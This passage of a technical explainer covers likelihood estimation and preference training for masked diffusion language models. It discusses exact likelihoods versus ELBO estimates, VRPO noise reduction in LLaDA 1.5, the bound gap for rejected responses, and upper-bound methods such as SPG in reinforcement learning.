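The ELBO for the same model and texts corresponds to a perplexity of 23.52, whichever rule the sampler uses. The perplexity under random unmasking cannot be higher than that, but every value in the last three columns is higher. The number of tokens per pass matters far more than the rule. The three rules are within 5% of each other with one token per pass, but with eight, even the best has a perplexity more than six times as high. Large models usually avoid such losses by unmasking several tokens together only when the network predicts each with high confidence, so these figures exaggerate the effect of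 parallel decoding in practice.

Turok and colleagues tested whether exact likelihoods reflect the quality of generated text by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to compare texts that the same diffusion model had written with different unmasking rules. Claude showed a clear preference in 14 of the 24 comparisons between rules, and each time it preferred the rule with the better exact likelihood. The ELBO cannot predict these preferences because it is the same for every rule.

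Exact likelihoods are calculated from the network's full probabilities for each token, even though LLaDA's published sampler always fills a position with its most probable token. Combined with a fixed rule for choosing positions, that sampler produces the same response to a prompt every time. If the likelihood reflected this, that response would have a probability of 1 and all others 0. Researchers also use the full probabilities when they score autoregressive models.

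### What an exact value costs

A fixed unmasking rule makes the exact likelihood computable. The rule always selects the same positions given the same visible tokens, so only one order can produce a particular response. Every other order has probability zero, which reduces the average over L! orders to a single product.

A program can compute that product by replaying the generation of the response. It starts from a row of masks, runs the network and applies the rule to choose the next position. It then records the log-probability of the response's token at that position, reveals the token and repeats. The sum of the recorded values is the exact log-likelihood. This takes as many passes as generating the response, which is L passes if the sampler reveals one token per pass and about L/2 if it reveals two. The program cannot save time by revealing more tokens per pass than the sampler does,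 because it would then compute the likelihood for a different decoder.

For DPO, a pair of 500-token responses would need 2,000 passes, 500 for each response through each of the two models, whereas an autoregressive model needs four in all. Storing the reference model's values would save half of the 2,000, but training would still have to compute gradients through the other 1,000. The gradient would also miss abrupt changes like the drop from 0.40 to 0.10 above, because it is computed along the current order and does not account for the possibility that the order may change.

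Turok and colleagues timed the calculation on texts of 1,024 tokens with a model of 110 million parameters. The exact value took 11.2 seconds per text, about 1,300 times as long as a single draw of the ELBO, which took 0.0085 seconds. For models trained to write in blocks, which can store the computation for finished blocks, the exact value took 56 to 60 times as long as one ELBO pass.

For short texts, computing the exact likelihood can take fewer passes than estimating the ELBO. Turok and colleagues also used LLaDA 8B to answer multiple-choice questions by picking the option with the highest likelihood. The options averaged 18 to 29 tokens, depending on the test, so the exact likelihood needed fewer passes than the 128 draws that LLaDA's developers use for the ELBO. It was also more accurate.

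| How the options were scored | Average accuracy on six tests, % |
|---|---|
| ELBO, 128 draws | 54.3 |
| Exact, highest confidence first | 56.8 |
| Exact, left to right | 58.5 |

Choosing between answers to one question resembles DPO's comparison of two responses, so the result suggests that the ELBO sometimes ranks responses wrongly. The best results came from left-to-right unmasking, which is not how LLaDA normally generates text, so they do not show that the score has to match the decoder in use. Using too few draws reduced accuracy much more. On a reading comprehension test with five options per question, the ELBO scored 19.0% with one draw, slightly below chance, and 55.4% with 128. The exact value under the highest-confidence rule scored 60.2% with about 21 passes per option.

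One way to get closer to the true value with less compute is to sample several random orders and average their probabilities before taking the logarithm. With two orders, the expected result for the two-token response is −1.498, which halves the gap between the bound and the true value. The estimate approaches the true log-likelihood as the number of orders grows, but each order takes L passes, and it still estimates the likelihood under random unmasking. Another way is to use a network built to support decoding in any order, for which Kuleshov and colleagues describe an exact estimator that needs only one pass.

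The replay method also has limits that more computing power cannot remove. It fails for samplers that choose positions partly at random, because many orders are then possible again. It also fails for samplers that mask or overwrite tokens they have already revealed, because many different sequences of corrections can then produce the same response. According to Kuleshov and colleagues, the LLaDA and Nemotron families can now correct earlier tokens in these ways, and no exact likelihood is available for them when they do.

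## Estimation noise and training on pairs

A diffusion language model can train on preference pairs with the DPO loss if ELBOs replace the log-likelihoods. Developers estimate each ELBO from a few random maskings, so the preference score of a pair changes every time they compute it. Zhu and colleagues regard this noise as the main obstacle to preference training, and they designed VRPO (Variance-Reduced Preference Optimisation) to reduce it. LLaDA 1.5, which they trained with VRPO, scores higher than both the model they started from and a version trained without the noise reduction. However, their measurements show that noise in the score poorly predicts which training settings work best.

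### Four estimates in one score

Write B(y) for the policy's ELBO for a response y, and B_ref(y) for the reference model's. The difference between them is the ELBO margin of the response. The preference score compares the margins of the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l:

score = β × [B(y_w) − B_ref(y_w)] − β × [B(y_l) − B_ref(y_l)]

The loss is still −log σ(score), but the score now contains four ELBOs, each estimated from n Monte Carlo draws. A draw is a random choice of masking level and masked positions.

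Suppose the four ELBOs for the answers about boiling an egg equal the log-likelihoods in the earlier example: −38 and −40 for the preferred answer, −35 and −32 for the rejected one. With β at 0.1, the score is 0.5. If the four estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5, the standard deviation of the score's error is 0.1 × √(4 × 5²) = 1. About 31% of the estimated scores would be negative, and anyone relying on one of them would wrongly conclude that training had favoured the rejected answer.

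### Why an unbiased score gives a biased loss

Each estimated ELBO is correct on average, and so is the estimated score, but the estimated loss is biased because the loss is a nonlinear function of the score. For example, suppose a pair has a true score of 0 and noise makes the estimate −2 half of the time and +2 the other half. The estimates average to 0, but the average of their losses differs from the loss at 0.

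| Score | Loss | Weight of the pair in the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| +2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| Average of the two | 1.127 | 0.500 |
| 0 (true score) | 0.693 | 0.500 |

An estimate that is too low by 2 adds 1.434 to the loss, while one that is too high by 2 removes only 0.566. If both errors are equally likely, they cancel in the average score but raise the average loss from 0.693 to 1.127. Because the loss is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that such noise can only raise the average loss.

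Noise in the score estimates affects training because it changes each pair's weight in the gradient, whereas adding the same amount to every pair's loss would have no effect. For a pair with a true score of 2, noise of ±2 gives estimates of 0 and 4, with weights of 0.5 and 0.018. Their average is 0.259, more than twice the correct weight of 0.119. For a pair with a true score of −2, the same noise gives an average weight of 0.741 instead of 0.881. Noise therefore makes the weights more alike, giving more weight to pairs that the policy already ranks correctly and less to those it gets wrong.

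Zhu and colleagues bound both kinds of error by V, the variance of the estimated score for a given pair:

average of |estimated loss − true loss| ≤ √V

variance of the estimated loss ≤ 4V

The proof relies on the slope of the loss, which always lies between −1 and 0, so an error of e in the score changes the loss by at most |e|. The average of |e| is at most its root mean square, which is √V because the score is unbiased, and this gives the first bound. The factor of 4 in the second bound appears because the proof goes from the estimated loss to its average in two steps, through the loss at the true score. A shorter argument removes this factor, because the variance of a quantity is at most its mean squared distance from any fixed number, and the estimated loss has a mean squared distance of at most V from the true loss.

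In the example, V is 4. The average size of the error in the loss is 1.0, against a limit of 2. The variance of the loss is also 1.0, against a limit of 16, or 4 by the shorter argument. The bias is only 0.434 because the positive and negative errors partly cancel. The bias also has a tighter limit of V/8, or 0.5 here, because the second derivative of the loss never exceeds 1/4. This limit is proportional to the variance of the score, so halving the standard deviation of the score cuts the limit to a quarter.

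The bounds for the gradient contain V and a second term, the variance of the score's gradient. Only the policy contributes to the second term, because the reference model is frozen.

An earlier version of the paper by Zhu and colleagues also separates estimation noise from the randomness of choosing which pairs go into a batch. The variance that each adds to the loss shrinks as the batch grows, but the bias does not, because each pair's loss is still too high however many pairs are averaged. With fixed computing power, a developer could therefore control the variance by using more pairs with one draw each, but would need better score estimates to reduce the bias.

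### More draws, spread out and shared

VRPO reduces the variance of the score in three ways, the simplest of which is to take more draws. The average of n independent draws has 1/n of the variance of one draw, so eight draws should cut the variance by a factor of eight. Scoring a pair takes four network passes per draw, one for each response under each model, so eight draws take 32 passes.

The program can also spend a given number of draws more efficiently. With eight passes available, it could pick eight masking levels (the paper calls them timesteps) and one masking at each, or two levels and four maskings at each. If it uses k levels with j maskings at each, the variance of the ELBO estimate is

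V_level/k + V_mask/(k × j)

V_level is the variance from the choice of level, since some levels give higher estimates on average than others. V_mask is the variance between maskings at the same level. The total k × j is fixed, so the second part is the same however the program divides the draws. Repeated maskings at one level don't average out the effect of choosing that level, so the first part is smallest when k is as large as possible, which means using a new level for every draw. Zhu and colleagues call this optimal allocation, and it needs no extra computation.

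The remaining technique uses the same draws for the policy and the reference model. Suppose that for the preferred egg answer, half of the draws hide easy words and half hide hard ones.

| Words hidden by the draw | Policy's estimate | Reference model's estimate | ELBO margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −23 | −24.8 | 1.8 |
| Hard | −53 | −55.2 | 2.2 |
| Average | −38 | −40 | 2.0 |

With shared draws, the estimated margin is always 1.8 or 2.2, close to the true value of 2. With separate draws, the policy may get easy words while the reference model gets hard ones, which gives a margin of 32.2. The reverse gives −28.2. The average is 2 in both cases, but the variance is 456 with separate draws and 0.04 with shared draws. When the draws are shared, the difficulty of the hidden words affects both models almost equally, so it cancels when the program subtracts one estimate from the other.

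At the start of training, shared draws give every pair the correct score of exactly 0, while separate draws give a random score. Sharing helps less as the policy moves away from the reference model. Zhu and colleagues found that the correlation between the two models' estimates fell from 0.999985 at step 20 to 0.999152 in the finished model. The variance that remains after the subtraction is roughly proportional to one minus the correlation, which rose more than fiftyfold. They computed the correlations across 128 examples, so the values probably also reflect the low ELBOs that both models give long responses, and may overstate how much of the noise cancels.

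Zhu and colleagues call this technique antithetic sampling, a name that usually refers to pairing draws with opposite errors to estimate a single average. Here the errors are similar, and the program subtracts one from the other. Statisticians call this using common random numbers, the term *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* uses. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* uses shared draws in reinforcement learning and adds coupled sampling, which is closer to the usual meaning of antithetic. Coupled sampling scores each random masking together with its complement, which hides exactly the tokens the first left visible. Each token then counts once in every pair of maskings, so an estimate cannot miss the hard words entirely.

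Zhu and colleagues suggest that their techniques would also work in PPO and GRPO without introducing bias, but this is true only for the log ratio of two likelihoods. PPO and GRPO use the ratio itself, and exponentiating a noisy estimate of the log ratio gives a value that is too high on average. If the true log ratio is 0 and the noise is equally likely to be +2 or −2, the average ratio is 3.76 instead of 1. Sharing draws between the two likelihood estimates would reduce this bias but not remove it. The team tested VRPO only with DPO.

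### Training LLaDA 1.5

Zhu and colleagues trained the instruct version of LLaDA 8B on 350,000 preference pairs, using each pair once. About 35% of the pairs were creative writing, 18% knowledge questions, 16% language-processing tasks and 14% mathematics, with smaller shares for recommendation, code, reasoning and safety. The team collected the pairs internally and removed duplicates and offensive material. They then used reward models to select good examples and replaced some preferred responses with the output of stronger language models, so the data reflect the preferences of other models as well as those of people.

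They estimated each ELBO from eight draws, each at its own masking level, and used the same draws for both models. They used the fixed-count form of the estimate. They set β to 0.2 and added the supervised fine-tuning loss with a weight of 0.05 to stabilise training. The run took about 405 hours of H100 compute, less than 0.5% of the compute used for pretraining. They did not search for better settings because they lacked the hardware.

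For comparison, they trained the same model with what they call naive DPO, which uses one draw per ELBO and does not share it. The last column of the table comes from three VRPO runs with different random seeds.

| Test | Fine-tuned model | Naive DPO | VRPO | VRPO, 95% interval over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.6 | 80.7 | 83.3 | 81.4–84.3 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 42.2 | 41.6 | 42.6 | 42.2–43.8 |
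| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 33.3 | 34.3 | 36.9 | 33.1–38.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 49.4 | 48.2 | 52.4 | 50.3–53.7 |
| MBPP (programming) | 41.0 | 41.4 | 42.8 | 40.4–44.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 62.2 | 62.0 | 66.2 | 62.8–67.4 |
| Arena-Hard (judged by GPT-4) | 10.0 | 11.9 | 14.3 | – |
| AlignBench (judged by GPT-4, out of 10) | 5.4 | 5.8 | 5.9 | – |
| MTBench (judged by GPT-4, out of 10) | 7.2 | 7.1 | 7.3 | – |

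VRPO has the best score on all nine tests, and naive DPO scores below the fine-tuned model on four. VRPO's intervals support its gains over the fine-tuned model on GSM8K, HumanEval and IFEval. For GPQA and MBPP the interval includes the fine-tuned model's score, and for MATH it starts exactly at that score. The team gives no intervals for the tests judged by GPT-4, because the judge adds its own variation. It also gives none for naive DPO, so we don't know how much that method's scores vary between runs.

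IFEval uses instructions that a program can check. One example from the paper is a prompt for a short biography with no commas and at least three highlighted sections. The fine-tuned model used commas throughout and inserted the words "highlighted section" four times. LLaDA 1.5 wrote five short sections with highlighted titles and no commas. Preference pairs are well suited to teaching a model to follow such instructions, because a rejected response can show it a specific mistake.

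The improvement also depends on how the model generates its answers. For each test, the team tried several samplers, block lengths and answer lengths for both models and reported the best result. When both models generated in blocks, LLaDA 1.5 led by about 4.5 to 5 points on GSM8K, HumanEval and IFEval. When both unmasked the most confident predictions first without blocks, it led by 0.9 points on GSM8K but trailed by 2.4 on HumanEval and 2.1 on IFEval. The loss contains no information about the sampler, so training did not directly favour blocks, and the paper does not explain why the gain is so much larger with blocks.

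The comparison with the fine-tuned model also cannot separate preference learning from imitation. Some preferred responses came from stronger models, and the additional supervised loss may have trained LLaDA to imitate them. The team does not report a run with only the supervised loss, which would have shown how much this contributed. Naive DPO is the better comparison here because, as described, the two runs differ only in how they estimate the ELBOs.

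Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a public set of 10,000 mathematics pairs, and the gains almost disappeared. VRPO scored 78.8 on GSM8K and 42.6 on MATH, only 0.2 and 0.4 above the fine-tuned model. Scores on these tests had standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.3 across the three runs on the larger data, so differences this small could be due to chance. Naive DPO scored 77.1 and 42.1, which is 1.5 and 0.1 below the fine-tuned model, so VRPO's advantage over it on this data was mainly that it avoided a loss.

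Other groups have since used VRPO. *DARE* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) implements it in an open framework for training diffusion language models and lists the original code as closed-source. This version raised LLaDA 8B from 76.5 to 81.9 on GSM8K and from 34.6 to 35.8 on MATH. As in the original results, the gain was clear on the easier test and small on the harder one. In the same framework, five reinforcement learning methods reached 82.3 to 85.6 on GSM8K and 39.2 to 41.0 on MATH. According to Yang and colleagues, two of these, d1 and Coupled-GRPO, amount to estimating the ELBO with one and two draws respectively, so a method with a different training signal can do well with very few draws.

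*DIFFA-2* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applied VRPO to a model that answers questions about audio recordings, built on LLaDA 8B. Training used about 3,000 pairs and four shared draws. A language model wrote the rejected answers, which were fluent but contained small errors about the recording, such as the wrong gender for a speaker. Accuracy rose from 68.2% to 69.6% on one audio test and from 59.4% to 60.5% on another. Neither study compared VRPO with naive DPO, so their results show that the method works outside the original team, but not that the noise reduction is responsible for the gains.

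### Does less noise explain the gains?

Zhu and colleagues tested the three techniques separately by training more models with different numbers and kinds of draws. They also measured the variance of the score and of the gradient, repeating the calculation eight times for each of 128 pairs. They recorded the gradient for only one part of one layer because storing the full gradient would have taken too much memory.

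| Levels × maskings at each | Shared draws | Variance of score | Variance of gradient | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 1 | Yes | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 66.2 | 14.3 |
| 4 × 1 | Yes | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 66.1 | 13.9 |
| 2 × 2 | Yes | 4.7 | 2.5 | 82.3 | 48.8 | 66.2 | 13.4 |
| 1 × 4 | Yes | 7.3 | 4.7 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 64.8 | 13.8 |
| 1 × 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 63.9 | 13.5 |
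| 4 × 1 | No | 2183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 65.8 | 15.6 |

Moving from one shared draw to eight raises scores on all nine tests in the paper, including the five not shown in the table. Most of the gain comes from the first four draws. Going from four to eight adds 1.2 points on HumanEval and at most 0.5 on any other test, which is within the variation between runs.

The variance of the score falls faster than the theory predicts. With one masking at each level, it should be proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of draws, so a variance of 44.0 for one draw implies 11.0 for four and 5.5 for eight. The measured values are 2.2 and 1.0. Zhu and colleagues cite the drop from 44.0 to 1.0 as confirmation of the theory but do not mention that the theory predicts only an eightfold drop.

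The single-draw measurement seems to be an outlier. The formula V_level/k + V_mask/(k × j) also applies to the score when the models share draws. Setting V_level to 6.8 and V_mask to 2.0 reproduces the measurements for 4 × 1 and 1 × 4. The formula then predicts 1.1 for 8 × 1 and 3.9 for 2 × 2, close to the measured 1.0 and 4.7. For a single draw it predicts 8.8, a fifth of the measured value. A few extreme estimates among the 128 pairs could have inflated that measurement. Alternatively, the team may have measured each setting on a policy from its own training run, and the noisiest run may have drifted furthest from the reference model. The paper does not specify which policy the team used.

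The same fit suggests that most of the variance comes from the choice of masking level, which supports spreading the draws over many levels. With four draws in total, using four levels beat using one on every test. To check whether a few very noisy levels cause the problem, Zhu and colleagues fixed the level at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. The score's variance was about twice as high at 0.8 as at the other levels, a small difference compared with the effect of sharing draws. The gradient's variance fell from 16.4 at 0.2 to 7.8 at 0.8, so a schedule that avoided high levels to reduce the score's variance would make the gradient noisier.

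Sharing draws has by far the largest effect on the variance of the score. Without it, the variance is 2183.7 (a standard deviation of 47), about a thousand times as high as with it. If the measurement used the training value of β, 0.2, each estimated ELBO has a standard deviation of roughly 117, while the margins that the loss depends on are usually a small fraction of that. The training loss stayed between about 0.4 and 1 with shared draws but was mostly in the tens without them. An untrained policy would have a loss of only 0.693 if the score were exact, so nearly all of the loss in the runs without shared draws was bias.

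This large error does not ruin training, so the variance of the score does not determine the outcome. The model trained on four separate draws beats the model trained on one shared draw on every test except HumanEval, eight of nine in all, although its score is about 50 times as noisy. The variance of the gradient predicts the results better, since it is lower for the four separate draws (10.6) than for the single shared draw (13.0).

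The reference model is frozen during training, so its estimates can affect the gradient only through the weight given to each pair. With a standard deviation of 47, the estimated score is almost always far above or far below zero, which makes the weight close to 0 or 1 more or less at random. In effect, training ignores about half of the pairs at each step and uses the other half at full weight. This is wasteful, but the remaining pairs still move the policy in the right direction, which would explain how naive DPO gains 2.1 points on GSM8K despite the noise.

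A comparison that the paper does not make supports this reading. Naive DPO uses one separate draw, so it differs from the 1 × 1 row of the table only in not sharing the draw. Sharing improves the result on four of the nine tests, worsens it on four and leaves one unchanged. With four draws, sharing helps on six tests, with the largest gain, 4.2 points, on HumanEval. Sharing adds no computation, so there is no reason to leave it out, but its effect on test results is far smaller than its thousandfold effect on the variance of the score.

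The Arena-Hard result goes against the theory. The model trained on four separate draws scored 15.6, the highest of all and 1.7 above the model trained on four shared draws. Zhu and colleagues argue that test scores depend on generalisation as well as optimisation, and that VRPO improves only optimisation. They suggest that separate draws "may expose the model to a broader diversity of data patterns", which could help on some tests.

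This suggestion seems doubtful because the policy trains on four random maskings of each response whether or not the reference model uses the same ones. Separate draws add variety only to the reference model's inputs, and the reference model is not trained. If that variety improved Arena-Hard scores, sharing maskings should also have lowered the score in the single-draw results, but the score rose from 11.9 to 13.5.

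Another possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is the loss of accurate weights. DPO normally stops training on a pair once the policy ranks it correctly by a wide margin. At a true score of 3, the weight should be 0.047, but noise with a standard deviation of 47 raises it to about 0.47 on average. Training on separate draws would then keep pushing the policy towards the preferred responses long after DPO would have stopped, and a judge like GPT-4 may reward the resulting style. The effect could also be due to chance. Each row of the table describes a single training run, and the team left Arena-Hard out of its test with three seeds because the judge's verdicts vary. Repeating the runs with and without shared draws would show whether the effect is real.

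### LLaDA2.0 with a single draw

The largest published DPO run on a diffusion language model omitted most of these techniques. For LLaDA2.0, Bie and colleagues trained on 1.5 million pairs with β at 0.1 and estimated each ELBO from a single random masking. LLaDA 1.5 used fewer pairs but eight maskings per estimate. Across all pairs, it therefore used 2.8 million maskings for each ELBO term in the loss, compared with 1.5 million for LLaDA2.0.

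Bie and colleagues do not state whether the policy and the reference model shared their draws. The measurements on LLaDA 8B give a rough idea of how much sharing matters. The variance of the score is proportional to β², so at a β of 0.1 the variance of 44.0 for one shared draw falls to 11, a standard deviation of about 3. With one separate draw, the variance would be about four times that with four separate draws, or roughly 2,200 at this β, a standard deviation of 47. The weights would then be nearly random, whereas with one shared draw they would be noisy but would still tend to be lower for pairs that the policy had learned.

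LLaDA2.0's likelihood estimates may be less noisy than LLaDA 8B's because it was trained to generate text in blocks. When it predicts the masked tokens of any block after the first, it has the complete text of the earlier blocks as context, even at a high masking level. Its estimates should therefore depend less on the masking level. No one has published the variance of the estimates for a model of this kind.

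The report on LLaDA2.0 also gives no scores from before and after the DPO stage, and the final model's benchmark average reflects pretraining, fine-tuning and DPO together. The results show that developers can include single-draw DPO in the training of a competitive 100-billion-parameter model, but not whether DPO improved the model or whether eight draws would have improved it more.

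## Where the lower bound misleads, and methods that avoid it

VRPO reduces the noise in ELBO estimates but not the gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood. This gap matters most for rejected responses, because their ELBO can fall far without the model becoming less likely to generate them. Experiments in reinforcement learning suggest that the problem reduces accuracy somewhat but does not stop models from learning. Researchers have proposed three preference methods that do not estimate the likelihood of a whole response, although two of them train on the same quantity as a one-draw ELBO.

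### When the gaps cancel

Let G(y) be the policy's bound gap for a response y, and G_ref(y) the reference model's. Each ELBO is the log-likelihood minus the gap, so the ELBO margin is

B(y) − B_ref(y) = log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − [G(y) − G_ref(y)]

The margin equals the log ratio in DPO only if the policy and the reference model have the same gap between ELBO and log-likelihood for that response. The margin is not a bound on the log ratio, because it subtracts one lower bound from another. Suppose the true log-likelihoods of the preferred answer about boiling an egg are −38 for the policy and −40 for the reference model, a log ratio of 2. Gaps of 1 and 2 would give ELBOs of −39 and −42 and a margin of 3, which is too high. Gaps of 2 and 0.5 would give a margin of 0.5, which is too low.

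The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so at first the gaps are equal and cancel exactly. Once training changes the policy, the preference score has an error of

β × {[G(y_l) − G_ref(y_l)] − [G(y_w) − G_ref(y_w)]}

The score is too high if the gap for the rejected response y_l has widened, or if the gap for the preferred response y_w has narrowed. To avoid any risk of overstating it, a developer would need upper bounds on two of the four log-likelihoods: the policy's for the rejected response and the reference model's for the preferred one.

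### Rejected responses

Suppose the two-token response from the earlier example is the rejected response in a pair, and training changes two of the network's four predictions.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a, nothing visible | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of b, a visible | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Probability of b, nothing visible | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Probability of a, b visible | 0.25 | 0.025 |
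| Order a, then b | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Order b, then a | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Likelihood (average of the two orders) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Log-likelihood | −1.386 | −1.386 |
| ELBO | −1.609 | −2.659 |
| Bound gap | 0.223 | 1.273 |

The likelihood stays at 0.25 because one order gains exactly what the other loses. The ELBO averages logarithms, so the drop from 0.10 to 0.01 outweighs the rise from 0.40 to 0.49. With β at 0.1 and no change to the preferred response, the preference score rises from 0 to 0.105 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.642, even though the model is exactly as likely to write the rejected response as before. With a sampler that always reveals *a* first, the rejected response has become more likely.

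Lowering the ELBO pushes all four predictions down, so the rise from 0.8 to 0.98 would have to come from other training examples, which change the same parameters. A milder version of the problem can occur without other examples. Suppose only the probability of a with b visible falls, from 0.25 to 0.0025. The likelihood drops by a fifth, to 0.2005, while the exponential of the ELBO drops to a tenth of its value. Training tends to produce changes of this kind. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the network's output score for that token is one minus the probability, which is 0.2 for a prediction of 0.8 and 0.75 for a prediction of 0.25. A step that lowers the ELBO therefore mostly lowers predictions that were already unlikely, which belong to orders that contribute little to the likelihood.

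For preferred responses, the error is limited. If both orders moved to 0.21, the ELBO would rise from −1.609 to −1.561 even though the likelihood had fallen from 0.25 to 0.21. But the likelihood is never lower than the exponential of the ELBO, so when the ELBO rises, the log-likelihood can fall by at most the starting gap between the two, here 0.223. If the ELBO margin of a preferred response exceeds this gap under the reference model, the response must be more likely than it was under that model. For a rejected response, no ELBO margin, however negative, guarantees that the response has become less likely.

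### Is the gap small enough to ignore?

Zhu and colleagues answer that the gap is small in a well-trained model and that it partly cancels in the loss. Both arguments are reasonable at the start of preference training but weaken as training proceeds.

The errors in a pair cancel only if both gaps between log-likelihood and ELBO change by the same amount in the same direction, but the loss favours opposite changes. Training can lower the ELBO of a rejected response by making the response less likely or by widening its gap, and it can raise the ELBO of a preferred response by making the response more likely or by narrowing its gap. Widening the first gap and narrowing the second both raise the score, so the two errors add up. The loss does nothing to make the gaps change equally, though this argument does not show how far they actually move.

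The argument from good training has a similar weakness. Pretraining makes a model's predictions under different orders agree because it fits them all to the same text. But the model can lower the ELBO of rejected responses by making those predictions disagree.

A rough calculation shows how large a change in the gap would matter. Based on the small models of Turok and colleagues, the gap for a 500-token response would be 36, although this figure may be too high. During LLaDA 1.5's training, the loss with shared draws fell to about 0.4, which corresponds to a score of 0.71 and, with β at 0.2, a difference of 3.5 between the two ELBO margins. If training changed the gap by a tenth, that alone would account for a difference of this size. For a 15-token answer, the gap would be about 1, and a change of a tenth would hardly matter.

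A direct test would score the same rejected responses before and after preference training, once with the ELBO and once by averaging the probabilities of several random orders. If the ELBO fell much further than the other estimate, part of the training would have gone into widening the gap between the ELBO and the true likelihood instead of making those responses less likely. Without this test, the best evidence is indirect. LLaDA 1.5 improved on all nine of its benchmarks, so the gap does not ruin preference training on pairs, but we can't tell from these results how much better the model would have been without the gap.

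### An upper bound for discouraged responses

Reinforcement learning is a good setting for studying the effect of the gap. In GRPO, a response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of its group. The advantages in each group sum to zero, so training puts as much weight on discouraging responses as on encouraging them.

*SPG* (Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues, 2025) introduces Sandwiched Policy Gradient, a method designed around this asymmetry. It aims to maximise the average of A × log π(y | x), where A is the advantage. Replacing the log-likelihood with the ELBO can only understate this quantity when A is positive, but overstates it when A is negative. With an advantage of −0.5, the two-token response in the table above should contribute 0.693 both before and after the change. With the ELBO, its contribution rises from 0.805 to 1.330, even though the true value has not improved.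 The method therefore uses the ELBO for responses with positive advantage and an upper bound for those with negative advantage, so that the whole objective is a lower bound on the true one.

The upper bound has the form

U(y) = (1/b) × Σ log(average of m_i × π(y_i | x, visible tokens)^b / t) + C

The sum runs over the tokens of the response, and each average runs over random maskings. The factor m_i is 1 if the masking hides token i and 0 otherwise, b is a setting of at least 1, and C is a constant that does not depend on the network. Unlike in the ELBO, the logarithm is outside the average. For the two tokens, the formula without C gives these values:

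| Quantity | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True log-likelihood | −1.386 | −1.386 | 0 |
| ELBO | −1.609 | −2.659 | −1.050 |
| U without C, b = 1 | −1.492 | −1.709 | −0.217 |
| U without C, b = 2 | −1.386 | −1.328 | +0.058 |

Training that lowered U would gain little or nothing from the false improvement, because U's gradient weights the orders more like the likelihood's gradient than the ELBO's does. The likelihood is a sum over orders, so its gradient weights each order by its share of that sum, which at the start is 80% for the order that reveals a first. The ELBO gives both orders 50%. The gradient of U gives more weight to confident predictions, so predictions in the a-first order get 67% of the weight when b = 1 and, in this example, exactly 80% when b = 2.

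Without C, U is not guaranteed to be an upper bound. With b at 1, the values in the table are below the true log-likelihood. The constant C is zero only if b is at least the number of tokens in the response. Wang and colleagues use values from 1 to 2 for responses of 256 tokens, so C grows without limit as the diffusion steps become finer. Training can ignore C because it does not affect the gradient, but an infinitely high bound gives no information about the likelihood. The reasons to use the method are its better-weighted gradient and its results.

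The estimate of U is also biased, because the logarithm of a mean over a few draws is too low on average. To make training more stable, the team uses an equal mixture of U and the ELBO for discouraged responses. They trained LLaDA 8B on tasks whose answers a program can check and compared four ways of treating these responses. In Countdown, the model must write an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number. The scores are averages over three answer lengths.

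| Treatment of discouraged responses | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of training | 77.4 | 32.7 | 45.5 | 68.8 |
| ELBO | 80.9 | 37.4 | 67.1 | 82.4 |
| Upper bound | 81.6 | 36.7 | 69.3 | 86.1 |
| Mixture | 83.1 | 38.4 | 69.9 | 90.0 |

Lowering the ELBO of bad responses works much better than ignoring them. It achieves more than half of the mixture's gain on every task, and nearly nine-tenths on Countdown, so in practice it does make bad responses less likely. The mixture scores between 1.0 and 7.6 points higher. On Sudoku, the ELBO version's reward rose quickly and then levelled off early, as one would expect if training had begun to widen the gap between the ELBO and the likelihood instead of lowering the likelihood.

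Still, some of the improvement may not come from the gap. The upper bound also changes how strongly training acts on each token, which could itself help. Wang and colleagues also used accuracy on the test questions to choose b and which checkpoint of each model to evaluate. The ELBO version has no b, so tuning b this way gave the other two a small advantage.

On Countdown, the score depended more on whether the masking of the responses matched the decoder than on the choice of bound. All four versions in the table use block-wise masking, which picks one block, leaves the earlier blocks visible, masks the later ones completely and masks tokens at random within the chosen block. This produces the kind of partly masked text that LLaDA processes when it generates in blocks. With fully random masking, the mixture's score on Countdown fell from 69.9 to 62.8, below the 67.1 of the ELBO with block-wise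 masking. On MATH500, the mixture lost 1.5 points with random masking, and the pure upper bound lost nothing.

Following the decoder exactly would remove both errors but slow training. Wang and colleagues reimplemented a method that trains on the probability of every generation step. On MATH500, with eight A100 GPUs, each update took 7.5 minutes, compared with 0.6 minutes for their own method, and the reimplemented method gave worse results.

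### Training collapse and the likelihood ratio

The gap can do more damage in methods that use a likelihood ratio, because the ratio exponentiates errors in the log-likelihoods. If the gap changes by 1 between the old policy and the current one, an ELBO-based ratio is wrong by a factor of 2.7. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *GDSD* that this bias can lower performance and even make training collapse. They also point to an error from the decoder. The correction for reusing old responses assumes that the old policy generated them with the probability in the denominator, but a sampler that keeps its most confident predictions generates them with a different probability.

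Tang and colleagues cite other researchers' experiments as evidence of the collapse and do not reproduce it with the gap as the only variable. Their explanation also combines the gap with estimation noise, which is enough on its own to make a log ratio unreliable. Their diagnosis is plausible, but they do not show that the gap alone can cause a collapse.

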